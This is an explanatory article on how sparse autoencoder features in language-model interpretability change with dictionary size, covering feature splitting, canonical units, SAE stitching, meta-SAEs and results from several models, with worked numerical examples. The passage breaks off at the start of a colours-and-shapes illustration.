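# How sparse autoencoder features depend on dictionary size and the scale of analysis

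## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what can "scale" mean for its features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its output. An SAE learns a long list of patterns, called its dictionary, and rebuilds each snapshot of the larger network's activity by adding up a few of them. Researchers choose the list's length before training. Lists of different lengths contain different patterns, which raises the question of how much a pattern reflects the network and how much it reflects the chosen length.

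### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in many interpretability experiments, the vector has 768 entries. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

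A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and interpretability researchers look for meaning in the directions of that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis behind this search. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". If the network represents a feature linearly, one fixed direction corresponds to it. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since some known representations are not single directions.

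Neurons seldom correspond one-to-one with features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap.

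*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, small enough to check by hand, of three features represented in two dimensions. The three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is present with strength *t*, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives *t* for that feature and −*t*/2 for the other two. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the three strengths exactly. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as it would be if none were present. The scheme depends on features being sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

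It also depends on the step that sets negative values to zero. Shi and colleagues pack two features into a single dimension, in opposite directions, each present with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.01, a decoder with this step accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear decoder accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. If two features that each align with their own neuron are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminates superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Dictionary methods can also recover interpretable directions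 where there is no superposition, so finding interpretable features with an SAE doesn't confirm the superposition hypothesis that motivated SAEs.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation **x**, a vector of *n* numbers, into a vector **f** of *m* numbers, where *m* is normally much larger than *n*. The decoder turns **f** back into an approximation of **x**. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write this as

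$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices *W* and the biases **b** are what training adjusts. In the original design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder's half is easier to picture as a sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

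Here **d**ᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix, is the decoder direction of latent *i*. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its encoder weights and decoder direction, and it is active on an input when *f*ᵢ is above zero. Latents are parts of the SAE, while features are properties that the studied network represents. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents match features, though nobody has shown that they do.

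Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 of the code, the sum of its activation values, times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. The researcher wants to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but uses L1 as a substitute because L0 changes only in whole steps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

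A sparsity term of some kind is necessary because reconstruction alone does not determine the code. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that one can rotate a dense code and reconstruct equally well, so no single coordinate need have a stable meaning. Allowing only a few latents to be active removes most of this freedom, because most rotations of a sparse code would make many latents active.

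SAEs grew out of sparse coding, a method from research on natural images that searches for the best code separately for each input. An SAE instead computes its code in a single pass, which takes far less computation on billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also chose this approach because they worried that a stronger search might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot use. The worry is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it empirically.

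Newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK drops the L1 penalty. For each input, the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 by choosing *k*. Every input then gets the same number of latents, however complicated it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets this number vary by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs. In a batch of *b* inputs, the SAE keeps the *b* × *k* largest values, so *k* becomes the average number of latents per input. After training there is no batch to rank against, so the SAE uses a fixed threshold estimated on the training data. Another common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises L0 itself, using an approximate gradient.

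### A reconstruction with numbers

In this example, a sparse autoencoder receives the activation **x** = (3.2, 3.9, 2.0). Its dictionary has five latents, each with a decoder direction of length 1, and its decoder bias is zero.

| Latent | Decoder direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose the encoder activates latent 4 with value 5 and latent 3 with value 2. The decoder computes

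$$5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (3.0,\ 4.0,\ 2.0)$$

which misses **x** by (0.2, −0.1, 0). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and L1 is 5 + 2 = 7. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75.

The same dictionary can also rebuild **x** perfectly, using latents 1, 2 and 3 at 3.2, 3.9 and 2.0. The error is then zero, L0 is 3, L1 is 9.1 and the loss is 0.91, so training would favour the shorter, slightly wrong code. If the researcher lowers λ to 0.01, the loss is 0.12 for the shorter code and 0.091 for the exact one, so training would favour the exact code, even though the activation and the dictionary are the same.

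The example also shows two side effects of the L1 penalty. The first is shrinkage, which affects every active latent. With λ = 0.1, the best value for latent 3 is 1.95 rather than 2.0, because the lower value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The second is that the penalty can fall without fewer latents being active. If every decoder direction is doubled in length and every latent's value is halved, the reconstruction doesn't change and L0 is still 2, but L1 drops from 7 to 3.5. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

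The encoder also has to learn how to find the short code. If it only projected **x** onto the five decoder directions, all five values would be positive. The two largest would be for latent 4 (5.04) and latent 5 (3.94), and from those two values the decoder would return roughly (3.0, 6.4, 3.2). The directions of latents 4 and 5 overlap, so both projections count the second entry of **x**. This is why the encoder usually has its own weights.

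### Which scale?

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents *m*, and it is the main subject from here on. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, so the overcompleteness, the ratio of *m* to *n*, ran from 1 to 256. As the dictionary grows, several narrow latents can replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Dictionary size is not the number of features in the network, which is unknown. It can also exceed the number of working latents, because some stop firing during training. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which about 12 million were live.

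Sparsity is a separate setting from dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) distinguish a dictionary's size, *m*, from its description length, the maximum number of entries needed for one input. They compare this to a language, which can have a huge vocabulary and short sentences. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same penalty coefficient and raised the dictionary size 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304. Average L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. Even so, unless the experimenter matches L0, a comparison between two dictionary sizes can also be a comparison between two sparsity levels.

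In machine learning, "scale" more often means the size of the model, which here is the model under study. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, covers Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Larger models usually have wider activations, so the same dictionary size is a smaller multiple of the activation width. A dictionary of 131,072 latents is 256 times the width of a 512-dimensional activation but only 32 times the width of a 4,096-dimensional one. When Bricken and colleagues write that "scale really matters", they mean the amount of data they trained the SAE on.

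Then there is the span of text that a latent covers. A standard SAE encodes each token without regard to the codes before it, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, even though the activation itself already carries information from earlier text. Several variants try to capture longer stretches:

- Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside a group of high-level latents and train them to take similar values on neighbouring tokens, with no such constraint on the rest.
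- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes training on the mean activation of a whole span, because latents for a concept often fire at scattered positions within it.
- *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes the case for predicting longer spans, on the ground that rebuilding single token states rewards surface detail along with meaning.

A latent can cover a lot of text but only a narrow topic, as one would if it stayed active through an entire article on beryllium.

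Lastly, a researcher can keep the dictionary fixed and group its latents after training, for instance by clustering those with similar decoder directions. The number of clusters then sets the level of detail. This is a form of coarse-graining, a term from physics for replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables and keeps some chosen behaviour. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of limit on detail. Implicit cutoffs come from the trained network, which has finite resources and can resolve only some of the structure in its data. Explicit cutoffs come from the analyst's tool, such as dictionary size and sparsity. Ideally, the finest detail the tool resolves would match the finest detail the network resolves.

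Greenspan and colleagues also warn against treating a single hyperparameter, such as SAE dimension, as a direction of coarse-graining. In a plain SAE, nothing in the loss ties a dictionary of 1,000 latents to one of 10,000, and the two are trained separately. If the smaller dictionary resembles a coarser version of the larger one, that is an empirical finding about that pair.

### Canonical units

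Researchers initially hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the network's true features. Leask and colleagues make this hope testable by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic.

Uniqueness means that there is only one such set, ignoring the order of the latents and their scale, which is arbitrary unless fixed by convention. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights would be evidence against uniqueness if they reconstructed about equally well at about the same L0 but some latents in one had no match in the other. Dictionaries of different sizes can't be fully paired, so the fair test is whether each latent in the smaller one has a counterpart in the larger.

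A complete set leaves out no needed feature. Reconstruction error by itself doesn't refute completeness, because slightly wrong directions or shrunken values would also produce it. Leask and colleagues therefore use a test they call stitching, in which they insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, which counts against completeness. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined SAE adds it twice. Passing this test shows only that a dictionary is complete relative to the larger one that supplied the latents.

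An atomic latent can't be divided into smaller units. A latent would not be atomic if its decoder direction were close to the sum of a few other directions with clear meanings, as when a "blue square" direction is roughly "blue" plus "square". The directions must be few and have clear meanings because an overcomplete dictionary generally allows many ways to write one direction as a combination of the others. To look for such sums, Leask and colleagues train a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE.

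Peng and colleagues use "atomic" differently. They assume that a sparse combination of dictionary entries gives every activation exactly, and that the inputs use those entries in enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can give the activations exactly with shorter descriptions, or with fewer entries and less than double the description length. The atoms are the entries of this dictionary. The definition doesn't require an atom's meaning to be indivisible, so a broad topic and a narrower topic within it can both qualify. A latent for tennis and a latent for Novak Djokovic could both be atoms in this sense, whereas Leask and colleagues would ask whether the Djokovic latent can be decomposed into "tennis", "Serbia" and "famous person".

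## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same small language model. The latents formed clusters of similar meaning, and the clusters grew with the dictionary. Their most detailed example is base64, an encoding that represents arbitrary data as text made mostly of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The middle dictionary has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the largest has many more.

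Two of the three latents were easy to interpret. Inside base64 strings, one fires mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. Both raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives far less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into a single token. A lone digit therefore suggests that the next token will not be a digit, and the model can use that even when the string itself is random.

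The researchers saw no obvious rule for the remaining latent until they looked at a token on which it fired strongly, "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the strings that most activated each of the three latents and found stretches of readable ASCII text only in the strings for this one. They had not been looking for a distinction between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes something else. They found it through the larger dictionary and could confirm it without the SAE by decoding the strings.

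Finer latents can also differ in what the model predicts next. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on the word "the" in mathematical prose and supports general continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has separate versions that support continuations specific to machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup"), and gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime"). SAE training does not use the model's predictions, so these differences are some independent evidence that the narrower latents track distinctions the model uses.

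Bricken and colleagues matched latents from one dictionary to the next by comparing their activations. For each pair of latents, they took the tokens on which one fires and computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activation values on those tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They repeated this on the tokens where the other latent fires and kept the larger result. Comparing a broad latent with a narrow one only on the broad latent's tokens can make the two look unrelated, because the narrow latent may fire on just a small fraction of those tokens. They linked the pair if the result exceeded about 0.4, a cut-off they picked partly to keep the graph small enough to display.

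When the dictionary grows, one latent may split into several, but several may also merge into one, so a latent in the larger dictionary can have two or more parents. The graph connecting latents across dictionary sizes is therefore not a tree, and the word "splitting" is slightly misleading. If growth only subdivided categories, the smaller dictionary's latents would be the upper branches of a tree, and a researcher could change the level of detail by moving up or down a branch.

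Splitting helped explain why small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. It would be odd for the model to use this layer's capacity for such latents, because it could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. In a larger dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction, which the small dictionary had lumped together.

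### The conjecture of an idealised feature set

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. Many of these "true features" would sit in tight clusters, because features that lead the model to similar predictions tend to have similar directions. For instance, several features for full stops in different contexts would all lead the model to predict a space and then a capital letter. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it returns one that covers about the same contexts less specifically. On this view, a small dictionary is a summary of the idealised one, and picking the correct size matters less than one might think.

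The conjecture fits base64 well. Merging is harder to explain, since a summary that blurs neighbouring features together would normally link each fine feature to only one broad latent. The conjecture also assumes that the finest latents are features of the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a finer set of latents could reflect structure in the model, but could equally improve the dictionary's training objective without recovering any additional features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) goes further and argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies" because of its objective. If so, the disappearance of a broad base64 latent is not evidence that the network lacks a broad representation of base64.

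*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests the conjecture in a network simple enough that the task limits how many meaningful features there can be. It compares the worry behind the conjecture to measuring a coastline, which gets longer, possibly without bound, as the ruler gets finer. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks of four bits each, where the answer is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The SAEs ranged from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at a penalty of 10 the features vanished. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing at every size tested.

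An SAE can reach a limit, at least in a toy network, but this depends on a penalty the researcher sets. In the parity network, researchers can tell from the task which penalties are too weak, but nobody knows in advance how many features a language model has. A researcher who chose the penalty there because it produced a plateau would be assuming the conjecture they were trying to confirm.

### One million, four million and 34 million latents

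The one-layer model was a very easy case. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. All three used the same L1 coefficient. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

| Dictionary size | Share of latents that were dead | Live latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
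|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 or 12 times as many live latents. A latent is counted as dead if it never fires in a sample of ten million tokens, so some of the dead latents may just be rare. A latent that fires at random on an average of one token in 12 million would have about a 43% chance of not firing in such a sample.

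Splitting appeared again. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco latent, the next has two latents close to it, and the largest has eleven. To explore such neighbourhoods, Templeton and colleagues ranked latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In the largest dictionary, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere in the world, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. In the same neighbourhood, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents. These are hard to describe as a result of splitting, because the smallest dictionary has no earthquake latent, and even its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

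Some concepts were still missing from the dictionary of 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for latents matching a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named the concept and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation.

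Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents, or a little less than once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent roughly coincided for the three dictionaries. They infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

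That rule extrapolates from only three dictionaries, and the counts are rough, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. The SAEs and the model were also trained on very similar data, so it is unclear whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or the model's. But the rule fits both kinds of change. Alcatraz comes up less often than San Francisco, so a latent for it should need a larger dictionary, whether or not a broader latent already covers it. If the rule holds, the list of features may never be complete in practice, because text always contains something rarer. But a concept without its own latent can still be represented in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City.

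*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the texts that activate them most strongly, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If this is right, the eleven San Francisco latents may overlap much more than we would expect from their names, since most of a latent's activations are weak. We also can't tell from neighbourhoods how much of a dictionary's growth goes to splitting and how much to new information.

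### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues devised stitching to tell these apart. They worked mainly with the eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which double in size from 768 to 98,304 latents and were all trained on the residual stream after the same layer. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Across the GPT-2 series, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, but the reduction per doubling shrank from 0.50 for the first to 0.07 for the last.

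A stitched SAE combines latents from a small dictionary and a larger one. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights and decoder direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of their contributions. The decoder bias is an average of the two original SAEs' biases, weighted by how many latents come from each. The weighting hardly matters because the two biases are nearly identical.

Whether an inserted latent lowers the error depends on how much of its contribution was missing. Suppose the small SAE's error on some input is the vector **e**, and the new latent adds its direction **d**, of length 1, with value *f*. The squared error then changes by

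$$\|\mathbf{e} - f\mathbf{d}\|_2^2 - \|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

This is negative when **e**·**d** is greater than *f*/2, meaning the small SAE was missing more than half of what the latent contributes. If *f* is 2 and the small SAE was missing 1.8 along this direction, the squared error falls by 3.2. If it was missing only 0.3, the error rises by 2.8, because most of the contribution now counts twice.

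Leask and colleagues inserted each of the 1,536 latents from the second dictionary into the 768-latent dictionary in this way, one at a time. They could predict the effect on the error from the highest cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and any direction in the small dictionary. Insertion usually lowered the error when this similarity was below about 0.7 and usually raised it when the similarity was higher. Trying every combination of latents would be impractical, so they used this threshold to sort them all into novel latents, which fall below it, and reconstruction latents, which fall above it and carry much the same information as something already in the small dictionary. For the Gemma dictionaries they set the threshold at 0.4.

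To get from the small dictionary to the larger one, they then proceeded in two stages:

1. They inserted the novel latents one after another. The error fell and L0 rose, because there were now more latents to be active.
2. They linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold, and treated each connected group as a unit. For each group, they removed the small dictionary's latents and put in the larger dictionary's. On average this lowered L0.

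Repeating these swaps gave a smooth path from 768 latents to 1,536 and then to 12,288. The error fell on average in both stages, and nearly all swaps lowered L0. Most individual swaps raised the error, however, plausibly because the larger dictionary's latents were trained to work together and do worse when only some of them are present.

One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller, 768-latent SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs and the smaller SAE's is 0.59 higher, as one would expect if the smaller SAE had no latent for the phrase. By this measure, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) are novel, and inserting them all into the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's,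 so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

Most of the mismatch comes from the change in dictionary size, not from noise between training runs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% when the sizes differed.

The groups also show what happens to information the small dictionary already captured. Some groups contain one latent from the small dictionary and several from the larger one, which is the feature splitting Bricken and colleagues described. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary is close to several in the small one, as a "blue square" latent would be close to both "blue" and "square". This second pattern, composition, is a more precise version of the merging in the earlier graph.

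The similarity thresholds are the least reliable part of this classification. An equal blend of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each, and just passes the 0.7 threshold. An equal blend of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel, even if the small dictionary holds all three parts and can rebuild the direction exactly. The 43% may therefore include some compositions. Inserting these would raise the error, and the results for single latents suggest that this is not the usual case. The Gemma threshold favors the opposite error, since a latent from the larger dictionary counts as a reconstruction at a similarity of 0.4, when the two directions share only 16% of their squared length. Both thresholds lie about where insertion stops helping, which is a sensible way to choose them, but the shares of novel latents in the two models are not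 comparable.

The largest GPT-2 dictionaries may also be undertrained, which could explain part of the shrinking gain from each doubling. Leask and colleagues trained all eight dictionaries on 300 million tokens. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubles the number of distinct activations it needs before its reconstructions stop improving. A dictionary of about 128,000 latents was still improving between 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens, when the share of variance it explained rose from 0.711 to 0.720. The comparison of 768 with 1,536 latents, which the most detailed results rely on, is the least likely to be affected by undertraining.

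Even so, the novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the London boroughs that have no latent suggest that a dictionary with tens of millions of latents can still miss features.

### Meta-SAEs

If large dictionaries contain compositions, it should be possible to take them apart. To do so, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used the BatchTopK design with an average of four meta-latents active for each direction. There were only 49,152 training examples, so the researchers went through them 2,000 times.

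The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The one for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R, among others. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The capital-E meta-latent suggests that the Einstein direction carries information about the spelling of the name as well as about the man.

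Leask and colleagues tested whether such breakdowns are meaningful beyond a few good examples. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explain each latent from the texts that activate it, and then explain each meta-latent from the latents it helps to build. They then gave the model the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

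That is well above chance, but the test is fairly easy. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so "sports" alone would usually be enough to identify rugby. The explanation of a meta-latent also draws on the same latents that are being tested. With four meta-latents per direction, each meta-latent helps to build about 85 latents on average, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The result shows that a latent's meta-latents are informative about it, but not that they add up to it.

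The latents share components, so they aren't independent of one another, but the reconstruction figures suggest that they aren't just sums of those components either. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. The rest could be noise, or it could be what makes each latent specific. A latent for Max Planck would share "scientist", "German" and "famous person" with Einstein's, and presumably something other than the capital E distinguishes the two.

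Comparing the meta-latents with the latents of smaller dictionaries gives better evidence for composition. The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse. The large dictionary's latents are therefore largely combinations of the latents that a smaller one learns. The idealised-set conjecture suggests the opposite, that the large dictionary's latents would be the parts that make up the small one's.

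However, someone also has to choose the size of a meta-SAE. If it had 49,152 meta-latents, as many as the dictionary has latents, with one active at a time, it could copy every direction exactly, and every latent would look atomic. The experiment used 2,304, about 5% of the dictionary, but the method gives no reason to prefer that number. A meta-SAE is also an SAE with its own limit on active latents, so its meta-latents may be compositions too. A smaller meta-SAE might well split "scientist" further. The experiment shows that the Einstein latent can be divided, but not where division stops. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs alone are unlikely to yield canonical units, remain unsure whether such units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

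Later measurements support the link with dictionary size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes meta-SAEs that also used four active latents on average but were a quarter of the size of the dictionary under study. For ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, the decoder directions shared more structure as the dictionary grew, and at the largest size the meta-SAE explained 55% of their variance. For Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, sharing stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, and the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance at the largest size. How far latents can be decomposed therefore depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on its size. The 55% is not a replication of the earlier 55.47%, because this meta-SAE was about five times larger relative to the dictionary it decomposed.

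### Evidence from larger models

Leask and colleagues studied two small language models and acknowledge that they had no very large SAEs. Later evidence from larger models comes mostly from related tests, and the most extensive of these had more encouraging results. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two large embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron that builds on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so these SAEs encode texts, unlike the others, which encode tokens.

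Most latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. When latents were compared by decoder direction, 72.6% in the Gemini model and 69.4% in Nemotron had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary, with no direction matched twice in the same dictionary. When they were compared by activations, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the small ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones.

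This is compatible with the stitching results because the two papers measured different things. Leask and colleagues checked which of the larger dictionary's latents were already in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues checked which of the smaller dictionary's latents were still in the larger one. The surviving 72.6% of 4,096 directions is about 3,000, which is just over 2% of a dictionary of 131,072, so a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents and still consist almost entirely of other ones. The result does rule out a simple picture of splitting in which narrow latents steadily replace broad ones.

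Some broad latents disappear as the dictionary grows and later come back. In the Gemini model's 512-latent dictionary, one latent detects the prefix "a" and catches at least 87% of cases for each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". The result at 2,048 latents looks like a clear case of splitting, because the closest equivalent still catches every "ah" but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", which now have their own latents. At 131,072 latents, a single latent again catches at least 93% of each, alongside separate latents for all four.

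That dip may come mainly from the limit on active latents rather than from dictionary size. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in their smaller dictionaries and up to 128 in the largest. When they raised the limit in the smaller dictionaries to match, the dip disappeared. They repeated the survival test with 128 active latents at every size, so its result doesn't depend on the changing limit.

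Peng and colleagues also interpret the San Francisco cluster differently. They call the Alcatraz and Presidio latents "molecules", mixtures that share a common part for the region, and attribute the clustering to this shared part. They think the sparsity penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries was too strong, and predict that with enough latents, and enough of them active, the shared part would get its own latent and the cluster would loosen. They have tested this only on letter prefixes in the Gemini model, where the median similarity between the decoder directions for related prefixes fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. The limit on active latents also doubled between those two dictionaries, so this comparison can't separate the effect of dictionary size from the effect of the limit.

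Small dictionaries can also contain latents that don't represent a coherent concept. In the 4,096-latent dictionary for the Gemini model, one latent fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the Transformers films. The 131,072-latent dictionary has separate latents for these topics. The smaller dictionary's latent grouped them because they share a word, so splitting it did not lose a broad feature.

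*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) makes the meta-SAE part of training instead of a test. The main SAE is penalized whenever a meta-SAE trained alongside it can easily reconstruct its decoder directions. In GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. Scores for how well automatic descriptions fit the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. On Gemma 2 9B, the same settings improved the description scores by 8.6%, but the SAEs had not finished training, and Levinson treats the result only as a sign of the effect's direction. He also concedes that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry, even if it can be split further.

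In GPT-2 Large, an ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which covered both "too hot" and "me too". An SAE trained with the penalty had a separate latent for each sense. The word "let" went from one latent to three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. Both SAEs had 20,480 latents and the same average L0, so these latents split because the training objective changed, not because the dictionary grew.

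## Why does the training objective produce finer features when it has room for them?

An SAE's loss penalizes reconstruction error and latent activity but not the number of latents, so training uses the available latents in whatever way lowers those two penalties. If there are latents to spare, one way training can reduce activity is to assign a latent to a combination of features that already have their own latents.

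### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Suppose every input has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1, and the six feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A small SAE can have one latent for each colour and each shape, while a larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations.

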